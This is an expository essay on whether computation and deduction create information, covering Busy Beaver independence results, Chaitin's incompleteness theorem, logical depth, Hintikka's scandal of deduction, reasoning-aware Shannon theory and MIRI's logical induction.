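Most mathematicians work from ZFC, the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms of set theory with the axiom of choice. If ZFC is consistent, then for large enough *n* it can't be used to prove the value of BB(*n*), the largest number of steps that an *n*-state Turing machine can take before halting, starting from a blank tape. A Turing machine can search through all proofs in ZFC and halt if it finds one that 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, this machine never halts. Suppose the machine has *n* states and someone proved the value of BB(*n*) in ZFC. Running the machine for more than BB(*n*) steps would then prove in ZFC that it never halts, and so that ZFC is consistent. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

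The smallest known Turing machine whose behaviour is independent of set theory has 215 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* credits it to Vladimir Reshetnikov, who formalised the result with Claude on 21 October 2026. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) presented the first explicit machine, which had 7,910 states. Stefan O'Rear had one with 748 states by the end of the same month, and Andrew Wade reached 432 in August 2025. Four new records followed within eleven days in October 2026, two with help from ChatGPT.

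Part of the saving comes from leaving out axioms. Ligocki and House explain that machines in O'Rear's line of work search for contradictions without the axioms of choice or regularity, because any contradiction in full ZFC can be translated into one that uses neither.

Mathematicians can't prove the value of BB(*n*) in ZFC for any *n* from 215 upwards, and the smallest such *n* may be much lower. It must be at least 6, because they could carry out the proof for BB(5) within ZFC. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson once conjectured that it is at most 20. After the latest discoveries about BB(6), he wondered in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* (Aaronson, 2025) whether it might be 7, 8 or 9.

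BB(215) nevertheless has low Kolmogorov complexity. A 215-state machine has 430 instructions with 861 options for each, so fewer than 4,200 bits can specify the machine that runs longest before halting. Adding a routine that simulates this machine and counts its steps gives a short program that prints BB(215). But nobody can prove in ZFC which machine it is.

### Are new axioms a kind of data?

Chaitin described the incompleteness results as showing that a theorem can't contain more information than the axioms behind it. A theory's axioms contain a limited amount of information, so determining more digits of Omega requires axioms that contain more. Chaitin concluded that mathematicians should be more willing to adopt new axioms, as physicists adopt new laws, when these explain a lot and fit what is already known.

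Michiel van Lambalgen, in *Algorithmic Information Theory* (1989), and Panu Raatikainen, in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (1998), both objected to this interpretation. The length of a theory's axioms is a poor guide to what it can prove. For example, adding to Peano Arithmetic the axiom that some randomly chosen million-digit number equals itself would make the axioms over three million bits longer without yielding any new theorems. Raatikainen also showed that the constant in Chaitin's theorem depends on how programs are encoded, so a different encoding can change the constant even if the theory stays the same.

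The Busy Beaver records illustrate the point about length. In February 2026 Matthew House adapted Wade's 432-state machine to two other theories. The version for Peano Arithmetic, which is far weaker than ZFC, has 372 states. The one for a much stronger theory, with an added axiom about very large infinite sets, has 493. These were only the smallest such machines anyone had built at the time, so the state counts don't measure the theories exactly. Still, the enormously stronger theory needed relatively few extra states.

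This criticism seems right, but it applies more to Chaitin's way of measuring axioms than to the advice to look for new ones. Gödel's theorems already show that any consistent theory of this kind leaves some questions open, and that answering them requires new axioms.

Whether a new axiom counts as external input depends on where the reason for accepting it comes from. A program can write down every possible axiom without help, since each is only a string of symbols, but it lacks a reason to accept one over another.

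Some new axioms can be justified without outside input. Anyone who trusts ZFC presumably also trusts that it doesn't prove 0 = 1, and can therefore add its consistency as an axiom. A program could repeat this step again and again. But as long as a program generates the axioms, another program can list all the theorems that follow, so Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies to the enlarged theory too.

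In other cases the reason comes from computation. Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that BB(5) was 47,176,870 because no one had found a longer-running machine in 30 years, and he was right. The same reasoning would have failed for BB(6). The longest-running six-state machine known in 1964 ran for 436 steps. By 1983 the record was in the millions, and it is now a tower of exponents. A failed search for a longer-running machine is inductive evidence and can mislead, but it comes from running programs, not from observing anything outside them.

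Suppose instead that a stranger hands over a number and says it is BB(215). This information clearly comes from outside, and if true it would be worth more than any theorem in the library. The recipient could in principle expose a false value. If the number is too low, some machine will halt after more steps than that, and if it is too high, no machine will halt at exactly that step. A true value would pass every test, but no finite number of tests would confirm it, because a machine that is still running might always halt later. Much the same is true of a law of physics. So Chaitin's comparison with science describes quite well how people might come to accept an axiom, but it doesn't follow that the evidence has to come from outside.

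### Logical depth

Program length doesn't measure most of what made BB(5) hard to find. In *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Grünwald and Vitányi acknowledge a related gap, which is that neither theory's measures distinguish meaningful from meaningless information. The measures also don't account for running time.

In the 1980s the physicist Charles Bennett proposed logical depth, a measure of the time needed to compute an object from a short description. The logical depth of a string is the running time of the fastest program that prints it, counting only programs within a fixed number of bits of the shortest possible length. Bennett's definition allows the extra bits because a program slightly longer than the shortest may be far faster.

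A string of a million zeros is shallow, because a short program prints it quickly. A record of a million coin tosses is shallow too, because the shortest way to produce it is to copy it into a program and print it, which is also quick. Deep strings have a short description that takes a long time to unpack. Bennett's example was a table of the positions of the Moon and planets over many years. The table contains little more information than the equations of motion and a set of starting positions, but it saves its owner the labour of calculating the later positions.

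The list of all 181,385,789 five-state machines, showing whether each one halts, is probably deep in this sense. A short program that contains the number 47,176,870 can reproduce it by simulating each machine for that many steps, which takes up to 8.6 × 10¹⁵ steps in total. The volunteers' programs avoid most of this work but are far longer. Nobody can rule out a program that is both short and fast, because logical depth, like Kolmogorov complexity, is uncomputable in general.

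Depth also obeys a conservation law, which Bennett called the slow growth law. A fast program can't turn a shallow string into a deep one, and random choices give it only a small chance of doing so. A slow program can, so computation can add depth. This explains why a table of results can be worth having even when its Kolmogorov complexity is close to that of the problem.

However, a long computation doesn't guarantee a valuable result. A program that scrambles a page of digits for a year before printing it may produce a very deep but useless string. Finzi and colleagues designed epiplexity to exclude content that, like this string, only looks random.

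## Can a deduction tell us something we did not already know?

A computation can run for years and still add almost no information by Shannon's or Kolmogorov's measure. Philosophers encountered the same problem in logic, where it arises even for arguments of two or three lines.

In the early 1950s Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap proposed a theory of semantic information, in which the information in a sentence is the set of possibilities it excludes. "It will rain tomorrow or it won't" excludes nothing, so it carries no information. D'Agostino and Floridi (2009), in *The enduring scandal of deduction*, give the measure as

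INF(*P*) = −log Pr(*P*)

where Pr(*P*) is the probability of the sentence *P* before any evidence comes in, and the logarithm is to base 2, as in Shannon's entropy.

Suppose we don't know whether the train is running, whether the bus is running, or whether Ana can get to work. That leaves eight possible combinations, which we can treat as equally likely. Someone reliable then gives us three premises. The train, the bus, or both are running. If the train is running, Ana can get to work. If the bus is running, Ana can get to work.

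Together the premises exclude five of the eight combinations, so they carry log₂(8/3), or about 1.42 bits. The conclusion that Ana can get to work excludes four combinations and carries 1 bit by itself, but the premises already exclude all four. Anyone who has the premises therefore gains zero bits from the conclusion. The same holds for every valid argument, because an argument is valid only if its conclusion is true in every possibility that the premises leave open.

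In 1973, the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka asked what the point of logic or mathematics would be if deduction never gives us new information. He called this problem the scandal of deduction. C. D. Broad had already called the unsolved problems about induction a scandal of philosophy.

At the other extreme, a contradiction has a probability of zero, so the measure assigns it more information than any other sentence. Bar-Hillel and Carnap accepted this odd consequence and wrote that a self-contradictory sentence "is too informative to be true".

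### Is the novelty only psychological?

Carl Hempel argued in 1945 that deduction adds nothing to its premises. We can deduce "this figure is a triangle" from "this figure is a right triangle", but the conclusion only repeats part of the premise. Hempel thought all deductions were like this, however long. He thought the Pythagorean theorem contains nothing "objectively or theoretically new" beyond the axioms of geometry, although it may be psychologically new to someone who hadn't noticed that the axioms imply it.

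According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Information*, Bar-Hillel and Carnap concluded that their theory wasn't designed to capture what people get from deductions, not that deductions were uninformative. They called the missing element "psychological information".

This names the missing element but explains little about it. The name also seems wrong, because human psychology doesn't explain why Lu's processors needed so long to factor RSA-260.

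Ludwig Wittgenstein held instead that deduction only makes up for the defects of ordinary language. In the *Tractatus* he claimed that in a suitable notation we could recognise the logical properties of sentences by "mere inspection". A truth table is such a notation. The table for the argument about Ana has eight rows, one for each combination of truth values, and a column for each sentence. Anyone can check at a glance that the premises are all true in three of the rows, and that Ana can get to work in each of those.

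Michael Dummett objected in 1991 that philosophers had tried so hard to justify deduction that they had made it useless. If recognising the premises as true already meant recognising the conclusion as true, anyone who accepted the axioms of a theory would know all its theorems. Mathematics would then be "merely a matter of getting things down on paper". Hempel could reply that accepting the axioms only commits us to the theorems, and that we may not realise we are committed to them. That seems fair, but something does change when we find out, and Hempel says little about that change.

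A more technical problem with Wittgenstein's proposal is that it fails for first-order logic. Truth tables work for propositional logic, which deals with whole sentences and words such as "and", "or", "not" and "if". First-order logic adds "every" and "some", and no program can determine in general whether one of its sentences follows from others. A program that could translate every sentence into a notation that showed this at a glance would be able to determine it, so no program can produce such a notation.

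Hintikka went further and called a measure of information that nobody can calculate "well-nigh absurd", because people need the concept of information to review what they know and don't know. That is probably too strong, since Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable and mathematicians find it useful. But Hintikka was right that a quantity we often can't determine is a poor description of the information a person has.

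D'Agostino and Floridi extend the objection to propositional logic. A truth table doubles in length with every extra question, so an argument about 300 yes-or-no questions needs about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Cleverer methods often avoid most of this work. But Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that a method that was always fast would also give fast methods for a huge class of other hard problems. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. If they are right, "mere inspection" fails even for sentences built only from "and", "or" and "not".

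### Hintikka's surface and depth information

Hintikka's own solution was to distinguish two kinds of information. Depth information is essentially Bar-Hillel and Carnap's semantic information, which deduction can't increase and no program can compute in general. Deduction can increase surface information, which is computable. Roughly, a description of the world counts as possible for surface information unless a limited amount of analysis exposes a contradiction in it, so further reasoning can still rule it out.

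An argument increases surface information when it has to introduce new individuals, meaning objects that the premises don't mention. Many familiar proofs in geometry do this. For example, to prove that the angles of a triangle add up to 180°, we can draw a line through one corner parallel to the opposite side. The angles between this line and the two sides that meet there equal the triangle's other two angles, and together with the angle at that corner they make a straight line. This proof depends on the extra line, which the theorem doesn't mention.

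The philosopher Sebastian Sequoiah-Grayson objected in 2008 that the theory covers too few deductions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that only some arguments in first-order logic yield surface information. Arguments in propositional logic yield none, and neither do arguments that deal only with the properties of things and not with relations between them, so the argument about Ana would still tell us nothing.

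Hintikka accepted this result for propositional logic because a mechanical procedure can settle any question in it. When he proposed the theory, few people had realized how slow such a procedure might be.

### Assumptions that go beyond the premises

D'Agostino and Floridi keep Hintikka's idea of levels but use a different criterion. Their criterion is whether a reasoner has to temporarily assume something that the premises don't provide. They call such assumptions virtual information, after the virtual particles of physics, which appear briefly and vanish.

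In some arguments, the reasoner considers only what is already given. For example, from "the train is running" and "if the train is running, Ana can get to work", we can infer that Ana can get to work. Anyone who has both premises and understands "if" can immediately take this step, which logicians call modus ponens. The same is true of inferring that the bus is running from "the train or the bus is running" and "the train isn't running".

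The original argument about Ana is different. We know that the train or the bus is running, but not which. Neither of the "if" premises applies yet, because we don't have the information that the train is running, or that the bus is. To make progress we have to reason by cases:

1. Assume that the train is running. Then Ana can get to work, by modus ponens.
2. Assume instead that the train isn't running. Then the bus must be, and Ana can get to work, again by modus ponens.
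3. Ana can get to work either way, so we can drop both assumptions and keep the conclusion.

In each case the reasoner temporarily acts on more information than anyone has provided. D'Agostino and Floridi compare this to two-dimensional creatures trying to fit a triangle onto its mirror image. The triangles match, but to see this the creatures would have to imagine lifting one out of the plane and turning it over.

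An inference has depth 0 if it needs no such assumptions, and depth 1 if it needs them but never has to make one inside another. Suppose instead that we didn't know which services were running but had four rules, one for each combination: if both are running, Ana can get to work; if only the train is running, she can; if only the bus is running, she can; and if neither is running, she can, because a neighbour will drive her. Assuming the train is running isn't enough to apply any of these rules. Within that assumption, we also have to assume that the bus is running, then that it isn't, and repeat both steps for the case where the train isn't running. This argument has depth 2, and with a third service and eight rules it would have depth 3.

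Searching for a proof takes more computation at each extra level. D'Agostino and Floridi show that a program can determine whether a conclusion follows at depth *k* in a number of steps that grows no faster than *n*²ᵏ⁺², where *n* measures the length of the premises and conclusion. If *n* is 100, the bound is 10⁴ steps at depth 0, 10⁸ at depth 1 and 10¹² at depth 2, up to a constant factor. Although any fixed depth is manageable in theory, none covers every valid argument in propositional logic.

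This fits factoring quite well. Computers multiply using simple logical operations on binary digits, so we can write the rules of multiplication as sentences of propositional logic. If we add the digits of 101 and 103 as premises, the digits of 10,403 follow at depth 0, because each operation's inputs determine its output. If we start from 10,403 instead, we can infer at once that both factors are odd, but we soon get stuck and have to try out values for other digits.

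The theory fits other cases less well. An argument of depth 0 can be any length, so a million steps of modus ponens still count as uninformative. Running the five-state Busy Beaver machine until it halts also counts as uninformative, although nobody could have known the result without doing it. Yet "the train is running or it isn't" has depth 1, because deriving it from no premises requires an assumption. D'Agostino and Floridi acknowledge that their system has no logical truths at depth 0, and point out that some logical truths are easy to prove anyway. Their theory explains why many short arguments are hard to find, but a full account of what deduction adds would presumably have to count ordinary steps too.

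They worked only with propositional logic. D'Agostino and Larese (2023) have since proposed a version for first-order logic, as an alternative to Hintikka's theory.

### What does it take to know something?

The same difficulty affects formal theories of knowledge. These usually include a rule that someone who knows *P*, and knows that *P* implies *Q*, also knows *Q*. Another common rule is that everyone knows all logical truths. Together these rules describe a logically omniscient reasoner, who knows every logical consequence of what it knows. If such a reasoner knew the rules of chess, it would also know whether White can force a win.

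In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) asks whether a theory of knowledge can allow for people "learning new things without leaving their armchairs". We could list the sentences a person knows without requiring the list to include everything that follows from them, but this wouldn't explain how or why the person knows the sentences on the list.

Aaronson takes an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Many people could quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591, but couldn't quickly name the prime factors of 1,591. The two answers have the same content, so do these people know the factors?

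Aaronson answers that knowing something often means knowing how to answer a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. Anyone who can multiply can answer questions like "Is 43 × 37 equal to 1,591?" But no one has published a fast method for ordinary computers to answer questions like "What are the prime factors of 1,591?" A person can therefore, without contradiction, have the first ability and lack the second.

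The same idea explains what mathematicians mean by a known prime. The largest known prime in 2011 was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. Nobody would accept "the first prime larger than 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1" as a new record, even though the phrase describes exactly one number, which is certainly prime, and a program could eventually print its digits. Aaronson suggests that this is because we have a fast way to compute the digits of 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1, but no provably fast way to compute those of the next prime.

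Aaronson shows that a reasoner can have every ability that follows from its basic ones and still be far from omniscient, with many things it is unable to do. If we know how to compute two things efficiently, we also know how to combine them, but such combinations don't let us compute everything. In 1965 Alan Cobham gave a short list of basic operations, such as addition and multiplication, and rules for combining them. Together they generate exactly the functions that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. However often we apply the rules, we never get a function outside this set.

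Aaronson doesn't claim to have solved the problem and raises several objections. A reasoner that has every ability on Cobham's list could never learn a new fast algorithm, unless it can have an ability without realising it. It may also be unclear which family a question belongs to. Testing whether a large number is composite (not prime) is hard for most people, but 432,150 is obviously composite to anyone who notices that it ends in 0.

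The objection about size seems the most serious for the question of new knowledge. Polynomial time describes how a method's running time grows with its inputs, so it doesn't measure the difficulty of a single input. Perfect play on an ordinary chessboard would take perhaps 10⁶⁰ steps, but because that number is fixed, it counts as efficient by Cobham's criterion. Factoring RSA-896 also counts as efficient, since a program that stores its two factors can output them at once. Aaronson replies that growth rates are usually a good guide to difficulty in practice. That is true, but it means that complexity theory explains why factoring is hard in general better than it explains what Weis learned about one number.

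### Communicating with someone who can reason

*Breaking through the classical Shannon entropy limit*, by Lastras, Trager and colleagues at IBM (2025), examines how much a sender can leave out of a message if the receiver can reason. In its example, Alice tells Bob that cows eat grass and that her pet doesn't, so she needn't add that her pet isn't a cow.

The full theory appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, as Lastras, Lenchner and colleagues' *New fundamental limits incorporating logical reasoning into Shannon's information theory*. Like Bar-Hillel and Carnap, they represent what someone knows by the possibilities it leaves open. Alice knows everything that Bob knows and perhaps more, and wants him to be able to prove some sentence, the query. Let *s* be the share of all possibilities that Alice's knowledge leaves open, *q* the share that the query leaves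 open, and *r* the share that Bob's knowledge leaves open. The fewest bits she can send on average, divided by the number of possibilities, is then Λ(*s*, *r* − *q*), where

Λ(*a*, *b*) = *a* log₂((*a* + *b*)/*a*) + *b* log₂((*a* + *b*)/*b*)

They call Λ the logical semantic entropy. The formula has two terms because Alice's message must meet two requirements. It must not exclude any possibility that her own knowledge leaves open (the share *s*), or Bob might believe something false. It must also exclude every possibility that Bob still considers open but the query rules out (the share *r* − *q*). The message may exclude or keep the remaining possibilities, so it needs fewer bits.

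Suppose there are ten yes-or-no facts, and so 1,024 possible combinations. Bob knows nothing, Alice has narrowed the combinations down to 256, and the query would narrow them to 768. The message must keep Alice's 256 open and exclude the 256 that the query rules out, while the other 512 don't matter. The limit is 0.5 bits per combination, or 512 bits. Sending everything Alice knows would take about 831 bits, and so would sending exactly the query. (These figures are averages and ignore a small overhead. The proof that no method can do better also assumes, roughly, that chance determines independently for each combination whether it stays open.)

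To approach the limit, Alice and Bob agree in advance on a short list of possible messages, and Alice picks one that does both jobs. Such a message usually excludes more than the query requires, so Bob can often prove more than Alice needed him to. Lastras and colleagues point out that this could be a security risk.

Alice can also leave out what Bob already knows, even if she doesn't know what that is. When she wants him to be able to prove everything she can, the limit on how much she can leave out is the same whether or not she knows what he knows. Bob first tells her how many possibilities he has not ruled out. She then sends a short label that many messages share, and he picks the message that fits what he already knows.

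The message doesn't have to preserve the exact wording either, because Bob needs only something logically equivalent, or in some cases less. The paper cites an estimate that about half the information in an average English sentence is in its meaning and half in the choice of words. In tests with ten facts and 1,000 examples for each setting, the new methods beat standard compression software by multiples, in a field where a gain of a few per cent is often significant.

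IBM Research's *What happens when information theory accounts for reasoning?* reports that the information needed to correct a mistaken Bob, divided by the information needed to inform an ignorant one, grows to infinity as the mistaken Bob's beliefs become more specific. The ratio grows because the information needed to inform the ignorant Bob falls to zero as his knowledge approaches Alice's. But in the paper's example, where Alice's knowledge leaves a tenth of the possibilities open, correcting the mistaken Bob always takes less than half a bit per possibility.

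The theory measures how much communication Bob can avoid by reasoning, but not what he gains from the reasoning itself. If the query already follows from what he knows, *q* equals *r* and no communication is needed, however hard the proof is to find, because the model assumes that Bob can find it. The practical methods also work with the full list of possibilities, and assume that Alice and Bob can convert sentences into such lists and back. That is easy for ten facts, which have 1,024 combinations, but for 300 facts the list would be as long as the truth table that made Wittgenstein's notation impractical.

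## How can a reasoner be uncertain about what logic has already settled?

In the theory of Lastras and colleagues, Bob can prove everything that follows from what he knows. Real reasoners can't, so they often have to guess. Few people know whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is a 7, although the definition of pi settles the matter. If they had to bet, most would sensibly put the chance at about 10%.

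*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) compares uncertainty about logical facts with ordinary uncertainty, using the example of a computer whose program we know. We might be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss we didn't see, and no amount of thinking will reveal how the coin landed. Or we might be unsure because the program reports whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, which we haven't worked out but could by thinking.

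### Why every theorem has probability 1

Standard probability theory does not allow the second kind of uncertainty. Under its rules, if *A* implies *B*, then *B* is at least as probable as *A*. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "the digit is a 7" is true in every possible case, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must be equally certain that the digit is a 7. By the same reasoning, every theorem has a probability of 1, however long its proof.

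The usual defence of these rules is about betting. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued in the 1920s and 1930s that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 20% chance that 10,403 is prime, and pays 20 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it is. He loses 20 cents whatever happens, so by this argument he is irrational. But the bookmaker only needed to know that 101 divides 10,403. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that this makes the standard implausibly strong, because a bookmaker can exploit anyone who doesn't know a logical fact that the bookmaker knows.

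No program can meet the standard for arithmetic, because it would have to give every theorem a probability of 1 and every refutable sentence a probability of 0, and no program can separate the two groups. Even where the standard can be met, meeting it takes work. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the laws of probability themselves "require computation in order to satisfy".

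### Probabilities that change through thought

The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950 and later coined the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that can change through thought alone. Good's main example was chess. The rules and the position already determine who wins with perfect play, but a player's estimate of the chance of winning rises and falls as the player analyses the position.

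*Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking, 1967) starts from the statistician Leonard Savage's complaint that the theory of personal probability would require someone betting on a remote digit of pi to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Suppose a $2 ticket pays $10 if a certain digit is a 7. With a 10% chance of winning, the ticket is worth $1, so we should decline it. If we could compute the digit first, we would buy the ticket only when it was sure to win, and gain $8 one time in ten. The computation is therefore worth 80 cents to us, and we shouldn't do it if it costs more.

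Hacking proposed requiring people to respect a logical fact only once they know it. Ben may give 10,403 a 20% chance of being prime until he learns of a factor, and then he must lower it to zero. This seems right but incomplete, because it doesn't determine Ben's starting probability and would have allowed 99% as well as 20%.

In 1983 Garber applied the idea to science in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Albert Einstein calculated that general relativity gives the right figure, and physicists counted this as strong support for the theory. Yet by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, evidence that is already certain can't raise the probability of anything. Clark Glymour had raised this puzzle, which philosophers call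 the problem of old evidence, in 1980.

Garber's answer was that physicists in 1915 learned a new logical fact, which was that the theory implies the old observation. Suppose an astronomer initially gives general relativity a 20% chance. She expects its equations to yield Mercury's observed shift with 90% probability if the theory is true, and with 10% probability, by luck, if it is false. When the calculation succeeds, her probability for the theory should rise to

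(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69

Garber showed that a reasoner can consistently be uncertain about such implications. Jeffrey's *Bayesianism with a Human Face* added conditions under which learning one raises confidence in the theory. But Garber's reasoner still has to know every truth of propositional logic, which no real reasoner can do.

### Is a number near 10⁵⁰ prime?

Prime numbers show how much a computation can change a reasonable probability. According to the prime number theorem, about one in every ln *N* whole numbers near a large number *N* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near 10⁵⁰, that is about one in 115. Leaving out the even numbers doubles the proportion, so a random odd number of this size has about a 2/115, or 1.7%, chance of being prime.

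Suppose a reasoner gets such a number and hasn't tested it. If the reasoner is calibrated, meaning that things it considers 1.7% likely turn out true 1.7% of the time, the entropy of its answer is

−0.017 log₂ 0.017 − 0.983 log₂ 0.983 ≈ 0.13 bits

An ordinary computer can then test the number in well under a second, without receiving any outside data. Learning that the number is prime gives log₂(115/2), or about 5.8 bits, of information, while learning that it is composite gives 0.025 bits. The average over many such numbers is the original 0.13 bits.

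A slower method shows the probability moving. Take 10⁵⁰ + 1, and suppose the reasoner sees nothing special about it. It isn't divisible by 3. A third of all numbers are, and no large prime is, so the probability that it is prime rises by half, to 2.6%. It isn't divisible by 5 or 7 either, which takes the probability to 3.3% and then 3.8%. By the time the reasoner has tried every prime up to 97 without success, the probability has reached 7.2%. But the next prime, 101, divides the number exactly, and the probability falls to zero. (A quicker route is to notice that 10⁵⁰ is 100²⁵, and that *x*²⁵ + 1 is always divisible by *x* + 1.)

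The reasoner's uncertainty grew from 0.13 to 0.37 bits before it vanished, so thinking about a question can temporarily make someone less sure of the answer. But a good reasoner can't expect its probability to rise or fall on average. Before the division by 3, the probability had a one-in-three chance of dropping to zero and a two-in-three chance of rising to 2.6%, which averages to the 1.7% it started at.

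These bits measure a change in the reasoner, not a property of the number. Someone who knew nothing about how common primes are, and put the chance at 50%, would gain a full bit from every test. That is about eight times the calibrated reasoner's average, only because this person started with a worse guess.

### A market in mathematical sentences

The prime number theorem gives a starting probability that a number is prime, but most mathematical questions have no such theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group in Berkeley, developed a general method that treats probabilities as prices in a market.

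A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner sets a price for every sentence it has considered and has to buy or sell shares at that price. A price of 10 cents means the reasoner gives the sentence a 10% probability of being true.

A separate program, called the deductive process, outputs more theorems each day. On day *n*, for example, it might output every theorem of Peano Arithmetic that has a proof of at most *n* characters. The aim is for prices to become accurate long before the proofs appear.

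The traders are programs too. Each day a trader takes the prices so far as input and places orders. It must be efficiently computable, meaning that its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. A trader can work without estimating whether any mathematical statement is true. For example, it can use only the fact that "not not *P*" means the same as *P*, buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other.

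A trader exploits the market if it can gain an unlimited amount while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50, and it gains 50 cents every day after that.

The definition values unsettled shares by considering every assignment of "true" and "false" that fits the published theorems and respects the meanings of words such as "and", "or" and "not". This matters for sentences that the axioms can never settle. If such a sentence costs 20 cents and its negation costs 30, a trader can buy both for 50 cents, and the pair is worth exactly $1 even though neither will ever be proved. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that if shares paid out only on proof, prices would measure provability instead, and the probabilities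 of a sentence and its negation wouldn't have to add up to 1.

The logical induction criterion requires that no efficiently computable trader can exploit the market. A reasoner whose prices meet this criterion is called a logical inductor. The criterion is a weaker version of the rule against Dutch books, since it protects the reasoner only from bookmakers with limited computing power, and only from losses that grow without limit.

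### Distant digits of pi

The criterion explains why 10% is a reasonable probability for an unknown digit of pi, provided the digit is far enough along. A program can compute the *n*th digit in time that grows as a fixed power of *n*, so a trader could know that digit by day *n*, and the price would approach $0 or $1. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use positions given by the Ackermann function, whose values soon become too large to write in ordinary notation.

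Suppose the price of a share in "this distant digit is a 7" kept returning to 5 cents, and a trader bought one each time. If a tenth of these digits are 7s, and no efficient method picks out where they fall, ten shares cost 50 cents and pay back about $1 once deduction settles them. The trader could gain without limit, and never risk much, by waiting for old shares to pay out before buying many new ones. If the price kept returning to 15 cents, another trader could make money by selling. So a market that no efficient trader can exploit has to price these sentences close to 10 cents. When deduction reaches a particular digit, the price of that sentence moves to 0 or $1.

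### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet the criterion. The program works through a list that includes every efficient trader, adding one more each day, and combines them into a single fund. It gives each trader a budget and scales down any order that could overspend it. Traders further down the list and those with larger budgets get smaller shares of the fund, which limits their combined possible losses to $2.

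The program then looks for prices at which the fund gains almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Suppose at a price of *p* dollars one trader orders 0.5 − *p* shares and another orders 2 × (0.2 − *p*), where a negative order means selling. At 30 cents the first buys 0.2 shares and the second sells 0.2, so the fund's orders cancel out. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist as long as orders change continuously with prices.

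On day *n* the program lets the fund gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, which is 50 cents on the first day, 25 on the second and so on. The total stays below $1 however long the market runs. If any one trader could gain without limit, the fund would too, because it owns a fixed fraction of that trader's orders and can lose only $2 on the rest. Therefore no efficient trader can exploit the market.

Continuity also deals with the paradox posed by the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and its shares are worth $1. Otherwise, they are worth nothing. Traders who could react to the exact price would make every price wrong. With continuous orders, the price settles so close to 50 cents that no trader can profit from the difference.

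### What a logical inductor can do

Several guarantees follow from this criterion. The price of every sentence must eventually converge, because if it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low, sell high and make 20 cents on each swing. The final prices obey all the laws of probability, with $1 for every theorem and $0 for every refutable sentence. Sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute keep a price strictly between $0 and $1, so the method doesn't get around Gödel's theorem.

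The second guarantee, timely learning, is probably the most relevant to whether reasoning can discover things. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. The only way to prove it for a given input *n* is to run the program, which might take until day 2ⁿ or much longer. From some *n* onward, a logical inductor nevertheless assigns a probability close to 1 by day *n* to the statement that the output for input *n* is 0, 1 or 2. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the next ones.

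Something similar holds for programs that never halt. If the six-state machine Antihydra runs forever but the axioms can't prove it, a logical inductor never becomes certain that the machine runs forever. But the inductor does stop expecting it to halt within a million steps, or within any number of steps that grows from day to day by a computable rule.

Finally, logical inductors are calibrated. If an inductor keeps giving the sentences in some sequence a probability of about 80%, and the share of them that are true approaches a limit, that limit is about 80%. The share might not approach a limit, because the truth of many sentences can depend on a single digit. If one unpredictable digit decides the next billion sentences, a reasoner that gives each of them 50% is doing as well as it can, but it will look badly calibrated for a very long time.

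Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that earlier writers wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty, and show that their algorithm has 12 of them. One of the remaining five is that a reasoner should approach certainty about a general claim, such as Goldbach's conjecture, as it checks more and more cases. No computable method can have this property and also be fully consistent in the limit.

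### Costs and criticisms

The algorithm is too slow to use in practice. To find each day's prices, it tries one list of fractions after another and checks each list against every combination of "true" and "false" for the sentences being traded. Each extra sentence doubles the number of combinations. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the result, describes the algorithm as "computable (though inefficient)".

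The guarantees also provide no useful deadline. "Timely" means that the *n*th price is accurate by day *n* once *n* is large enough, which may take an extremely long time. Better engineering can't fully solve this. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence and every level of confidence, a deadline by which the price would reach that level if the sentence were provable. Then a sentence that missed a deadline would have no proof, so the program could determine which sentences are provable, which no program can do.

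We also can't focus the algorithm on one problem. It considers all sentences and patterns in a fixed order, so someone curious about Goldbach's conjecture has to wait. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version of the work, adds that the way the inductor updates its beliefs "is not very transparent".

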